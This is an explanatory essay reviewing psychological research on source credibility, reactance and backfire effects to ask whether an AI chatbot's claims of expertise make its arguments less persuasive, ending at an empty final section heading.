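# When AI claims of authority backfire on the people it is persuading

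## What is a claim of authority, and what would it mean for one to backfire?

A claim of authority is an attempt to persuade by pointing to who holds a view instead of giving reasons for it. Rhetoricians have argued since antiquity about how well this works. The question now also applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can change what people believe about politics, conspiracy theories and charity. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) survey that work in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* and note that the models appear to be more persuasive than people. It is less clear how they persuade. A chatbot can present many facts, but it can also claim to know best, which might undo some of the change in belief that the facts produced.

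Suppose a town is about to vote on replacing a set of traffic lights with a roundabout. A resident who leans against the idea asks a chatbot whether the change would make the junction safer. The chatbot answers, "Yes. Trust me, I have expert knowledge of this." If it offered evidence instead of claiming expertise, it might answer, "Yes. At the four junctions where the county did this, injury crashes fell from 31 to 12 in three years." The second answer could be false, but the resident can look up the crash figures. The first gives the resident nothing to look up, so accepting it requires trusting the chatbot.

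### Four ways to seem worth believing

Source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy an audience takes a speaker to be. The definition goes back to Carl Hovland's group at Yale, who studied persuasion in the years after the Second World War. Expertise concerns whether the speaker is in a position to know the truth, and trustworthiness whether the speaker would tell it. A speaker can easily have one without the other. For example, a used-car dealer may know exactly what is wrong with the gearbox, but a sensible buyer still discounts what the dealer says about it. Because the audience judges credibility, a speaker cannot secure it just by claiming it.

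Self-claimed authority, the plainest kind, is a speaker's own statement that it is expert, experienced or reliable, such as "I have expert knowledge of road safety." Ascribed authority is expertise or rank that someone else gives the speaker through a label, title or role. The town's website might introduce the chatbot as "our senior traffic engineer," even if the chatbot never describes itself that way. Cited authority appeals to experts, institutions or sources other than the speaker, as in "The state transport department recommends roundabouts at junctions like this one."

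A speaker can also argue well without mentioning anyone's credentials. A chatbot might say, "Cars enter a roundabout slowly and at a shallow angle, so a mistake there rarely ends in a side-on crash at full speed." A resident who finds this sensible may well conclude from the reasoning that the chatbot knows about roads, but could accept the reasoning without trusting the chatbot.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Rhetoric* sets out Aristotle's three means of persuasion, which modern researchers usually call ethos (the speaker's character), pathos (the listener's emotional state) and logos (the argument itself). Aristotle considered character almost the most effective of the three. But ethos in his sense covers everything in a speech that makes the speaker seem fair-minded and worth believing, and merely announcing one's expertise is the crudest way to achieve that. According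 to IE University's *Ethos*, Cicero thought that speakers gain authority when the audience sees them as worthy of trust, and that listing their own virtues does not produce it.

Different kinds of authority claim are hard to tell apart when researchers label real conversations. Moore and colleagues had a language model score each message from an AI persuader for ethos, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (dominant). Their instructions define ethos as the speaker building up its own credibility, and they exclude other people's expertise unless the speaker is clearly using it to boost its own standing. Yet in the short example of ethos in the body of the paper, a persuader passes on what an emergency-room doctor told it. This could count as cited authority, because the doctor is the expert, or as self-claimed authority, because the speaker is showing off its contacts. Gong, Wang and colleagues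 (2026) draw the line differently in *Persuasion Index*. Their software scores texts mostly by matching word lists, and its "authority and credibility" score covers expertise and institutional trust together. The score also falls when a writer hedges or hesitates, so deleting the word "perhaps" can raise it without adding any claim about anyone's authority.

### Three outcomes that go by one name

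Suppose a group of residents rate how far they agree, from 0 to 100, that the roundabout would make the junction safer, and their average is 40. The chatbot then argues in favour, giving its crash figures but making no claim about itself, and the average rises to 50. A similar group, also starting at 40, reads the same message with "trust me, I have expert knowledge of this" added, and ends at 46. The claim has backfired because it made the message less persuasive. The chatbot still moved the second group its way, by 6 points instead of 10, so anyone who looked only at that group would think the claim had worked.

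If the second group had ended at 37, the result would be a boomerang, meaning that the audience finishes further from the speaker's position than it began. This is a much stronger outcome and needs a stronger explanation. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* links boomerangs to emotionally charged settings, such as when the persuader is insulting or people have already announced their opinion in public. With these numbers the boomerang is also a backfire, since 37 is below 50, but a boomerang is not always a backfire. If the plain message alone had driven residents down to 35, and the message with the claim had left them at 37, the result would still be a boomerang, even though the claim helped a little.

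Many authors use "backfire" and "boomerang" interchangeably, as *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* observes of research on climate messages. This is misleading here, because evidence against boomerangs then looks like evidence against backfire.

The third outcome is a loss of trust in the speaker, which the roundabout question doesn't measure. Residents might end at 50 with or without the claim, but those who heard it might come away thinking the chatbot is somewhat boastful. If one of them asks it about a medicine next month, they might discount the answer. A claim could even persuade people at first and still reduce the chatbot's influence later. To detect this, researchers have to ask separately about trust in the speaker, or bring people back for a second conversation on another topic.

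All three outcomes could have the same psychological causes, such as reactance (the motivation to restore a freedom a person feels is threatened) or persuasion knowledge (noticing that someone is trying to persuade, and how). But a finding about one outcome may not apply to the others.

### Measuring a change of mind

Most experiments ask people for their belief, show them something persuasive, and ask again. Moore and colleagues used the 0 to 100 scale and also repeated the question after every message from the AI. Their AI argued for the statement if the person started at 50 or below, and against it otherwise. They then scored each conversation as

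persuasion delta = (belief after − belief before) × s

where s is +1 if the AI argued for the statement and −1 if it argued against. A person who goes from 30 to 42 while the AI argues in favour scores +12. One who drops from 80 to 71 while the AI argues against scores +9. Positive always means movement in the AI's direction.

This measure can mislead because answers on such scales are noisy. Someone whose settled view is about 45 might click on 30 in a hurry, and next time click on 45. Because 30 is below 50, the AI would have argued in favour, so the person scores +15 without having been persuaded. The same happens in reverse at the top of the scale. Extreme first answers tend to be followed by less extreme ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If the AI always argues towards the other side of the scale, this drift looks like persuasion.

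A control group mostly separates persuasion from other causes of a changed rating. In the control conversations that Moore and colleagues ran, a participant might rate the statement "Social media are making people stupid" and then chat with the AI about whether dogs are better than cats. Any change in that rating comes from noise, repeated questioning or boredom, so the persuasive effect is the additional change seen in the persuasive chats. The baseline is rough because there were only nine control conversations, but the persuasive chats produced clearly more change.

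Add a control group to the roundabout example, and suppose that it drifts from 40 to 42.

| Group | Start | End | Change | Change beyond control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated chat (control) | 40 | 42 | +2 | 0 |
| Evidence only | 40 | 50 | +10 | +8 |
| Evidence plus claim, backfire | 40 | 46 | +6 | +4 |
| Evidence plus claim, boomerang | 40 | 37 | −3 | −5 |

In the backfire case, the claim lowers the result by 4 points whichever column one uses, because the drift affects both groups and cancels. A test for backfire therefore doesn't need the unrelated chat, as long as it has a group that saw the same message without the claim. A test for a boomerang needs the unrelated chat to measure the drift. If the control group had slid to 34 by itself, then the chatbot would have raised the score of a group that ended at 37.

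Even with a control group, these measures capture only what people say they believe. Moore and colleagues warn that asking the same question repeatedly may encourage people to stick to their answer. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, also worry that participants guess what an experiment is for and behave accordingly.

### Why counting claims is weak evidence

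Moore and colleagues examined whether people were persuaded less in conversations where the AI talked up its credibility more. They averaged the ethos scores over each conversation, allowed for the person's starting belief, and found that more ethos went with less persuasion. They rightly call the analysis correlational and exploratory.

A chatbot's claims of authority depend partly on what the person says to it. A resident who writes "what would you know, you're a computer" is likely to get a reply about the computer's qualifications, and is also unlikely to change their mind, whatever the reply. Stubborn people would then hear more claims and change their minds less, so the claims would look harmful even if they had no effect. Controlling for starting belief does not solve this, since two people can both start at 40 and differ a great deal in how stubborn they are.

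Counting authority language can also give the opposite result. Gong and colleagues ran their software over a set of arguments from the AI company Anthropic, for which readers had given their attitudes before and after reading, and found that the language of authority and credibility went with more persuasion. This need not contradict Moore and colleagues, who studied live conversations and a narrower kind of claim. The result is also not strong. The model built on the software's 15 main scores classified 52% of the Anthropic cases correctly, but answering "not persuasive" every time would have done better, since only about a third of the cases counted as persuasive.

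Random assignment accounts for the stubborn resident. If a coin flip decides who sees the claim, both groups will have about the same share of stubborn people, and any difference between the groups comes from the claim or from chance. Ruling out chance takes a large sample. If individual changes of belief have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment needs nearly 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point backfire at the usual significance level. The ethos result from Moore and colleagues is based on 32 conversations, although they found an effect in the same direction in 750 debates from earlier research.

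It also matters what the experiment randomizes. One design adds a sentence claiming authority to a fixed message, which isolates the effect of the claim. Another instructs an AI to stress its credibility and lets it write the rest. That is closer to how a deployed chatbot would behave, but a sentence about credentials can replace a sentence of evidence, especially under a length limit such as the 300 characters per reply that Moore and colleagues set. A drop in persuasion might then come from the missing evidence rather than the claim.

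### The other "backfire effect"

Readers who know the phrase "backfire effect" probably know it from a different debate, about whether correcting a false belief can strengthen it. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published five experiments in which students read mock news articles, some of which included a correction of a politician's false claim. In two of the five, the correction increased belief in the claim among people already inclined to believe it. The best-known case involved conservatives and the weapons of mass destruction that American forces never found in Iraq. Journalists took this to mean that facts are useless, but Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, says the results never supported that conclusion.

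Later work cast doubt on the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised topics, where backfire would be expected, and found none. A 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that 37% of single-question measures had shown a backfire, against 8% of those that combined several questions, as would be expected if much of the effect is noise. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation directly in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. They had people rate 21 false claims, corrected the claims for only some participants, and asked everyone to rate them again three weeks later. No claim backfired more among people who saw the correction than among those who did not. The claims that seemed to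 backfire most were those that uncorrected people rated least consistently, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 in the two experiments. Nyhan himself now calls such effects extremely rare.

Researchers still disagree about how much corrections help. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputes a meta-analysis that found no reliable benefit for science topics, but even that meta-analysis estimated that corrections helped slightly on average.

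None of this settles whether claims of authority backfire. Correction studies compare showing people evidence with showing them none, to test for a boomerang, where the evidence pushes beliefs the wrong way. Testing a claim of authority means comparing a message with the same message plus the claim. Adding the claim could make the message 4 points less persuasive even if boomerangs never happen. In both cases, there is reason to be suspicious of results that rely on a single noisy question or lack a control group. One finding from the correction research also bears on credibility. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, corrections generally did not backfire, but results were mixed when the researchers picked scenarios that made readers sceptical of the correction. The rating scales showed no backfire, while the open-ended answers did. As an example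 of how this might happen, the paper describes a city spokesperson whose denial looks self-serving to people who already distrust local government.

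## When does a speaker's expertise make people less persuaded?

Psychologists have studied how a speaker's credibility affects persuasion since the early 1950s, and they have mostly found that people are persuaded more by speakers they consider expert and honest. There are two kinds of exception. Sometimes people accept that the speaker is an expert, and this makes the message less persuasive. In other cases, the speaker tries to look like an expert and fails, which lowers the audience's opinion of the speaker.

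### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students at Yale a booklet of four short articles on current questions, including whether a nuclear-powered submarine was practical yet. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publication. Some students saw the submarine article credited to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and others saw the same text credited to *Pravda*, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy. The students had no reason to connect the survey with the booklet, because Hovland and Weiss presented the survey as a national opinion poll and the booklet as a visiting lecturer's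 class exercise.

For each type of source, the researchers took the share of cases in which a student's opinion moved towards the article and subtracted the share in which it moved away. The result was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones, such as *Pravda*. Yet the students learned the facts about equally well from both, averaging 3.36 correct answers on a four-question quiz about each article when they trusted the source and 3.26 when they didn't.

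The results varied widely around the averages. Oppenheimer outscored *Pravda* by 36% to zero, but on the future of cinemas a Hollywood gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine, with 16.7% against 12.9%. That small difference is probably noise, since each figure comes from about 30 readings. A more serious problem, as Hovland and Weiss point out themselves, is that no group read the articles unsigned. Without that baseline, the experiment can't show whether Oppenheimer's name made the article more persuasive or *Pravda*'s name made it less so, and therefore doesn't test for backfire.

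Four weeks later the students answered the same questions again. The trusted sources' effect had fallen by 10.7 points to 12.3%, while the distrusted sources' effect had risen by 7.4 points to 14.0%. Psychologists call this delayed gain the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggest that distrust at first stops people accepting what they have learned, but fades faster than their memory of the content. A student may still remember reading *Pravda* but no longer think of it when discussing submarines. In 1953 Hovland and Herbert Kelman reported that reminding people of the source restored the difference between trusted and distrusted sources. The 1951 result is based on the 61 students who attended all three sessions, out of 223 who took some part.

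A source's credibility can also have a delayed effect. In three experiments, *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* found that weak messages from credible sources became more persuasive over time when readers had focused mainly on the communicator. The proposed explanation is that people later rebuild their opinion from what they remember, which is that a credible source was in favour.

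*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of such research, mainly to advise practitioners on when to use a source of high credibility and when to use one of low credibility. The general advantage of credible sources was well established by then, but the review found that high credibility makes a source less persuasive under certain conditions. It also found that researchers had looked for those conditions mostly in the message and in the person receiving it.

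### Who bothers to weigh the arguments

The best-known account of when credibility matters is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments. People who are willing and able to do that take what the model calls the central route, and their opinion depends on how good the arguments are. Others take the peripheral route and rely on an easy cue, such as the speaker's job title.

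*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested this on 145 students at the University of Missouri. They all heard a recording arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half believed the university might introduce the exam the next year, when it would affect them, and half believed it was ten years away. Half were told that the recording was based on a report by a local high school class, and half that it came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor. Some students heard strong arguments that relied on statistics, such as test scores that had recovered at universities with the exam. Others heard weak arguments that relied on opinion and anecdote, including one about a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

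The scores below are in standard units, and higher scores mean more support for the exam. A separate group that heard no recording scored −0.18.

| Arguments | Stakes for the listener | Expert source | Non-expert source | Advantage of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | High | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Weak | High | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.20 |
| Strong | Low | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.52 |
| Weak | Low | 0.25 | −0.64 | 0.89 |

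Students with something at stake paid little attention to who had written the report. Strong arguments shifted their views by about 1.1 units, and the expert label by about 0.1. Among students who would leave long before the exam, the label shifted views by about 0.7 units and strong arguments by about 0.3. Each of the eight groups had only about 18 students, and the test for whether the label mattered more at low stakes barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

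Expertise did not reduce agreement in any row of the table. The closest result to a boomerang effect came from the two groups that heard weak arguments from high-school pupils. They agreed less than the students who had heard nothing, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Students also rated how qualified the author was to speak on the topic, from 1 to 11. The Princeton label raised the average rating from 5.7 to 6.8. Strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6, more than twice as much. Students gave the speaker's voice worse marks when the arguments were strong, so they weren't simply rating everything more highly. Good evidence seems to make a speaker look more qualified than an impressive affiliation does, at least when the audience hears the evidence before judging.

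### Real expertise that gets in the way

In the simple version of the model, a speaker's expertise either makes people more persuaded or has no effect. It can make them less persuaded only by changing what they think about while they listen, or how confident they are in those thoughts. Researchers have found examples of both.

A speaker's expertise can make people less persuaded when they already agree with the speaker. In 1978 Brian Sternthal, Ruby Dholakia and Clark Leavitt published experiments in which people read an appeal for a consumer protection agency, attributed to either a highly credible or a moderately credible source. The highly credible source was more persuasive, as usual, among readers who were initially unfavourable, but the moderately credible source was more persuasive among those already in favour. The researchers suggested that when supporters doubt the person making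 their case, they feel it needs help and think up arguments of their own, whereas they can leave the case to a leading expert. A resident who already favours a proposed roundabout, for example, might support it more strongly after hearing a neighbour argue for it clumsily than after a flawless talk by the county's chief engineer.

A year earlier, Dholakia and Sternthal (1977), in *Highly Credible Sources*, had found that low credibility also helped when people's own behaviour served as a cue to their attitude. Without that cue, high credibility did not reduce persuasion. They interpret this partly through self-perception theory, which holds that people often work out their own attitudes by looking at what they have done, much as an observer would. People who have gone along with an expert can attribute it to the expert's authority. That explanation is harder to use when the source has little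 credibility, so they naturally conclude that they agree with the message.

A speaker's expertise can also strengthen an audience's objections. In two experiments reported in 2006, Zakary Tormala, Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty had people read a message and told them only afterwards who it came from. When the arguments were strong, readers had mostly favourable thoughts, and learning that the source was credible made their final attitudes more favourable. When the arguments were weak, readers had mostly unfavourable thoughts, and a credible source could leave them less favourable than a source with no credibility. The researchers' explanation is that people who learn a source is credible assume they were reacting to sound information. They then become more confident in whatever they thought of the message, which helps the speaker only if those thoughts were favourable.

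Timing seems to matter. The Missouri students knew the source before they heard anything, and those with a lot at stake were no harder on weak arguments from the Princeton commission than on weak arguments from the high-school class. Knowing the source first can affect how people interpret each argument, especially an ambiguous one, whereas learning it afterwards can only change how they feel about a judgement they have already formed. It is also unsettled which sources make people surer of their objections. Later experiments that looked separately at messages opposing the reader's own view found that weak ones gave readers more confidence in their thoughts when the source *lacked* credibility, perhaps because people defending an opinion welcome any excuse to dismiss the other side.

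Related work by Tormala and Petty suggests that people who successfully argue against a message become more certain of their original opinion if the source is an expert, while their certainty stays the same if the source is not. Most persuasion experiments would miss this effect because the opinion itself doesn't change. Someone at 40 on the roundabout question could reject a traffic engineer's argument, still answer 40, and be harder to persuade next time.

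Experts may be more persuasive when they sound less sure of themselves. In experiments that Uma Karmarkar and Tormala published in 2010, people read a favourable restaurant review by either a professional food critic or an amateur with no particular knowledge of food. The reviewer sounded either certain or tentative about the rating. Amateurs were more persuasive when they sounded certain, but critics were more persuasive when they sounded tentative. Karmarkar and Tormala attribute this to surprise. Readers expect critics to be confident, so a hesitant one makes them look more closely at the review. This helped critics only when the review's arguments were strong.

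### Speakers who praise themselves

In nearly all of these experiments, someone other than the speaker, usually the experimenter, supplied the credentials (ascribed authority). A speaker who says "I am the leading expert here" also gives the audience an impression of their character, which the audience may not like.

In 2006, Jeffrey Pfeffer and colleagues directly compared self-praise with praise from an intermediary. They asked people to imagine being a senior editor at a publishing house, negotiating with an experienced author over a book. Some read a passage in which the author's agent praised the author's record, and others read the same praise from the author. People thought better of the author, and in particular liked the author more, when the praise came from the agent. Agents are paid to flatter their clients, but the participants made surprisingly little allowance for that. The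 researchers also found that people were more willing to help someone praised by an intermediary. These effects on liking and helpfulness make it plausible that self-praise would weaken an argument about something else, such as road safety, but they don't show that it does.

Speakers can also imply that they know something by sounding confident. In 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people judge the testimony of witnesses. Confidence by itself made a witness more credible. But when a piece of testimony turned out to be wrong, witnesses who had been sure of it lost more credibility than those who had not, and a hesitant witness could end up more credible than a confident one. The researchers concluded that people care about calibration, which is how well a speaker's confidence matches how often the speaker is right. A witness who says "I think the car was blue, but I'm certain about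 the number plate" loses little credibility if the colour is wrong, whereas the same mistake by a witness who was certain about everything gives the jury reason to doubt the number plate too.

Confident speakers are therefore more persuasive at first, but they lose more trust if a listener finds an error. Many listeners never check, so confidence still works on them. If the chatbot in the roundabout example claims expert knowledge and then gives four crash figures, a resident who finds one of them wrong has more reason to distrust the other three than if the chatbot had been tentative.

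### What "I am an expert" tells a listener

Disliking boasters is not the only reason to mark them down. A perfectly calm listener could also treat a claim of expertise as evidence against it, and Bayes' rule shows when. The rule gives the probability of something after new evidence, from its probability beforehand and how often the evidence turns up when the thing is true and when it is false. For a claim of expertise,

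P(expert | claim) = P(claim | expert) × P(expert) / [P(claim | expert) × P(expert) + P(claim | non-expert) × P(non-expert)]

where P(expert | claim) means the probability that a speaker is an expert, given that the speaker has claimed to be one.

Suppose a resident thinks it equally likely that a speaker is or isn't an expert on road safety. The resident also believes that 30% of experts say "I am an expert" in a conversation like this, and 60% of non-experts do. Then the probability of expertise after hearing the claim is

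(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 0.33

Now suppose that the speaker instead shows a credential the resident can check, such as an entry in a public register of engineers. If 60% of experts would show one, but only 2% of non-experts could manage it, the probability becomes

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.31 ≈ 0.97

The same figures also give a meaning to silence, because a speaker who makes no claim has done something that experts do more often.

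| What the resident observes | Probability that the speaker is an expert |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
| A bare claim of expertise | 0.33 |
| No claim of expertise | 0.64 |
| A checkable credential | 0.97 |
| No credential | 0.29 |

A bare claim of expertise raises a speaker's credibility if experts are more likely than non-experts to make it, and lowers it if they are less likely. Here non-experts are twice as likely to make the claim, so it halves the odds that the speaker is an expert. When a flight attendant calls for a doctor, someone who answers "I'm a doctor" is usually believed, and rightly, since few people would falsely volunteer for that.

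A claim of expertise counts against the speaker only if experts make it less often than non-experts do. Being easy to make isn't enough, because a claim that everyone makes equally often carries no information. Experts must therefore have some reason to hold back. They might have something better to say, such as the crash figures, or they might worry about looking insecure to people who know the field.

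A fall in credibility should then make the message less persuasive. Suppose experts are right about questions like the roundabout 90% of the time and non-experts 60%, and the resident starts out 50% confident that the roundabout is safer. A speaker with a 0.33 chance of being an expert is right 70% of the time, so the resident should be 70% confident after hearing the speaker say it is safer. Without the claim of expertise, the same opinion would leave the resident 79% confident, or 75% if the resident inferred nothing from the lack of a claim. The claim has therefore backfired by between 5 and 9 percentage points. It has not caused a boomerang, because the resident is still more confident than at the start. Even a speaker known to be a non-expert would raise the resident's confidence to 60%. A boomerang would occur only if the resident thought the speaker was wrong more often than right,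 perhaps because the speaker was lying.

The rates in this example are invented, and the model is only as good as the listener's estimates of them. It covers only the speaker's expertise, not their trustworthiness.

The model also assumes that people do the arithmetic. The Missouri students with nothing at stake mostly took the label at face value, and listeners like them might take a bare claim at face value too. The model can't explain the 2006 experiments with weak arguments either. Under Bayes' rule, a more reliable source always makes its message more believable, but those readers believed in the source's expertise and found the message less convincing because of it. The model also leaves out feelings. A resident might be sure that the speaker is an expert and agree that experts are usually right, but still resent being told to take the expert's word for it.

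## Why do people resist being told what to think?

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people resist influence when it seems to take away a choice they believed was theirs. He used the term "reactance" for the motivation to win that choice back.

### How a threatened freedom changes a belief

*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) divides reactance theory into four steps. A person starts with a freedom, something they know they could do or think and feel capable of. Then something limits or removes that freedom. This arouses reactance, and the person tries to get the freedom back.

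Suppose the resident in the roundabout example wants to make up their own mind, and the chatbot says, "I'm the expert here, so you have to accept this." The resident can restore their freedom to decide directly, by turning further against the roundabout. They can also restore it indirectly, by supporting a neighbour who argues with the chatbot, or they can decide that the chatbot is useless. This freedom is easy to restore because nobody can stop the resident from holding an opinion.

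Reactance is rarely the only thing affecting how a listener responds to a message. *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom* (Sensenig and Brehm, 1968) points out that the message may also contain persuasive information, come from an apparent expert, or concern something the listener cares little about. Sensenig and Brehm therefore expected reactance to weaken a message's influence (a backfire) more often than to reverse it (a boomerang).

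Their own experiment did produce a boomerang, using messages that contained no arguments. Women at Duke University rated on a 31-point scale whether federal aid to church-run schools should stop. Each then expected to write an essay on whichever side another student chose, and received a note that seemed to come from that student. The note always picked the side she already favoured. In the control group it read, "I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you," with "disagree" replacing "agree" where needed. The other participants got a blunter version, "I've decided we will both agree with this."

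Students who got the polite note became 1.4 points more extreme in their original opinion. Those who got the blunt note and expected no more barely moved. But those who expected blunt notes for all five of their essays moved 4.2 points away from their own opinion, apparently because someone had ordered them to defend it. The three groups rated the sender about equally likeable and competent, so a lower opinion of the sender does not easily explain the result. The effect may be fragile, however. *The Effect of Implied Threats to Behavioural Freedoms* (Eyres, 1974) used the same design, and its main analysis did not support the original finding.

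### Measuring reactance

For decades researchers mostly inferred reactance from its consequences, such as people moving away from the position a message argued for, and Brehm doubted that anyone could measure it directly. In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tested four accounts of what reactance consists of, using health messages that either respected or threatened readers' freedom to choose. Their data best fit the intertwined model, in which reactance is a blend of anger and negative thoughts. Researchers measure it by asking people how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them. They also have people list the thoughts they had while reading, and count those that argue against the message.

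Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis, which pooled 20 studies with 4,942 participants, supported the intertwined model. A newer meta-analysis, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), pooled 33 studies and found that language threatening people's freedom correlated with anger (0.21) and negative thoughts (0.17). Both anger (−0.23) and negative thoughts (−0.18) correlated negatively with persuasion.

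These correlations are small, and they imply an even smaller effect on belief. If forceful language reduced persuasion only by making people angry, its total effect would be the product of the two correlations, 0.21 × −0.23 ≈ −0.05. If individual changes of belief have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 0 to 100 scale, that is a backfire of about 2 points. Detecting it reliably would take about 1,600 people per group, four times as many as a 4-point backfire would need. This estimate is rough because counterarguing might add to the effect, while people who disliked the advice from the start may be both angrier and harder to persuade, which would exaggerate the link between anger and persuasion.

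Another recent meta-analysis, by Ma, Ebesu and Dillard, covered 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. According to Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, it also found a consistent but weak link between reactance and persuasion. The number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted, which is a reason to be careful with analyses that count an AI's assertive phrases. But repetition may matter in a long conversation. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a proposed "reactive spiral", in which one threat leaves a person more sensitive to the next.

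### Does authority make it worse?

An authority gives people a better reason to comply but also puts them under more pressure. *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption* (Bushman, 1998) draws opposite predictions from this. A warning from the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesperson on public health, could make a product seem either more dangerous or more tempting as forbidden fruit.

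In 1976 James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders published an experiment with signs in campus restrooms. According to Macmillan's *Social Influence*, one sign politely asked people not to write on the walls, while another ordered them not to "under any circumstances." After two weeks there was more graffiti where the harsher sign hung. Pennebaker and Sanders also varied the signature, and signs in a university police chief's name attracted more graffiti than signs in a grounds official's name. Reactance would explain this, but so would a police chief's order being a better target for a joke.

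Bushman and Angela Stack found a similar pattern in 1996 with labels on violent television programmes. Wren's *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* summarises their three experiments, in which warning labels increased interest in the programmes, especially when the warning came from the Surgeon General. People who generally dislike being told what to do found the labelled programmes particularly attractive. Programmes with labels that only described the content drew less interest than those with labels that also advised viewers.

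Bushman's 1998 experiment is closer to a test of backfire as defined here, because it added an authority to information. He offered 360 students three kinds of cream cheese. Some saw a label giving the percentage of calories from fat, others saw the same label plus a Surgeon General's warning about heart disease, and the rest saw no label. The fat label alone made students want the full-fat cheese less. Adding the warning undid about two-thirds of that reduction, although this difference was not quite statistically significant. When students chose a cheese to eat, both labels moved their choices towards lower-fat options about equally. So compared with the fat label alone, the warning may have made the full-fat cheese more tempting without changing what students ate. As Bushman acknowledges, the warning added the risk of heart disease as well as the Surgeon General's authority, so the experiment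 can't isolate the effect of authority.

In *Reactance to Recommendations*, Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) varied the source separately. They showed 130 students four possible granola bar recipes, with ratings for taste and calories. One recipe was tastier and lower in calories than another. Students then read a strong recommendation for or against one of these two, from either *Health and Fitness* magazine or a stranger at a shopping-mall taste test. The table gives the share who chose the better recipe.

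| Recommendation | From the stranger | From the magazine |
|---|---|---|
| For the better recipe | 60.0% | 70.6% |
| Against the worse recipe | 68.8% | 70.6% |
| For the worse recipe | 61.1% | 86.7% |
| Against the better recipe | 58.8% | 92.9% |

The stranger's advice made little difference, but the magazine's advice against the better recipe seems to have driven students towards that recipe. Of the students who got the magazine's advice, 93% chose the better recipe, compared with the roughly 60% expected if they had simply ignored the magazine. They also found the decision much harder (7.8 out of 10) than students who got the same advice from the stranger (2.9). But each group had only about 16 people, and the choice was hypothetical. Surprising advice from an expert may also have made students recheck the ratings, which showed which recipe was better.

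The experimenters presented the magazine as an expert source, and the food labels cited the Surgeon General, so none of these authorities praised itself. The experiments also mostly measured what people wanted or chose, whereas an AI arguing about a roundabout is trying to change a belief.

If authority provokes resistance by threatening a freedom, reminding people of that freedom should reduce the resistance. In a study published in 2000, Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual had someone ask strangers for bus money. About 10% gave some, but nearly half did when the request ended with a reminder that they were free to accept or refuse. According to Gong and colleagues, Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis of this technique found that acknowledging people's autonomy significantly increases compliance. But Rosenberg and colleagues note that such reminders can be useless or even counterproductive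 when the message is already gentle.

### Telling reactance from its rivals

A claim of authority could also fail because people recognise it as a tactic. In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in their persuasion knowledge model that people learn over their lives how others try to influence them. Recognising a tactic changes its meaning for them, so a shop assistant's compliment becomes part of a sales pitch. In experiments that Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani published in 2000, people were more likely to see a flattering salesperson as insincere when they had attention to spare to think about the salesperson's motives. People don't necessarily resist a tactic they recognise, since they may consider it fair.

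Or listeners may give a speaker's word less weight because they doubt the source, without being annoyed or having any argument against what the speaker said. In the Bayesian example, an unsupported claim of expertise lowered the odds that the speaker was an expert.

| Explanation | Anger | Counterarguing | Belief | What should reduce the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Rises | Rises, even against sound advice | Moves less towards the speaker, or moves away | Reminding people that the choice is theirs |
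| Persuasion knowledge | Rises if the tactic seems unfair | Focuses on the speaker's motives and methods | Moves less if people distrust the tactic | Evidence that the speaker has nothing to gain |
| Discounting | No change | No change | Moves less, but usually still towards the speaker | Proof that the speaker is reliable |

The clearest way to tell doubt from resentment is to give the chatbot a credential that residents can check. If they discount the chatbot because they doubt its expertise, the credential should make it more persuasive. If they resent being told what to think, a response called reactance, the credential won't remove the resentment and could increase the pressure they feel. Another test is for the speaker to insist on something the listener already believes, as the notes at Duke did. Unlike doubt about the speaker's expertise, reactance gives the listener a reason to abandon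 that belief.

In practice the explanations overlap. Noticing that someone means to persuade can arouse reactance, and angry people often belittle the speaker, so a low trust rating after the message fits any row of the table. Insults and poor arguments also produce anger and negative thoughts, even when nobody's freedom is at stake. Researchers therefore also need to ask whether people felt the message threatened their freedom, ideally before asking what they think of the speaker.

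### Machines that give orders

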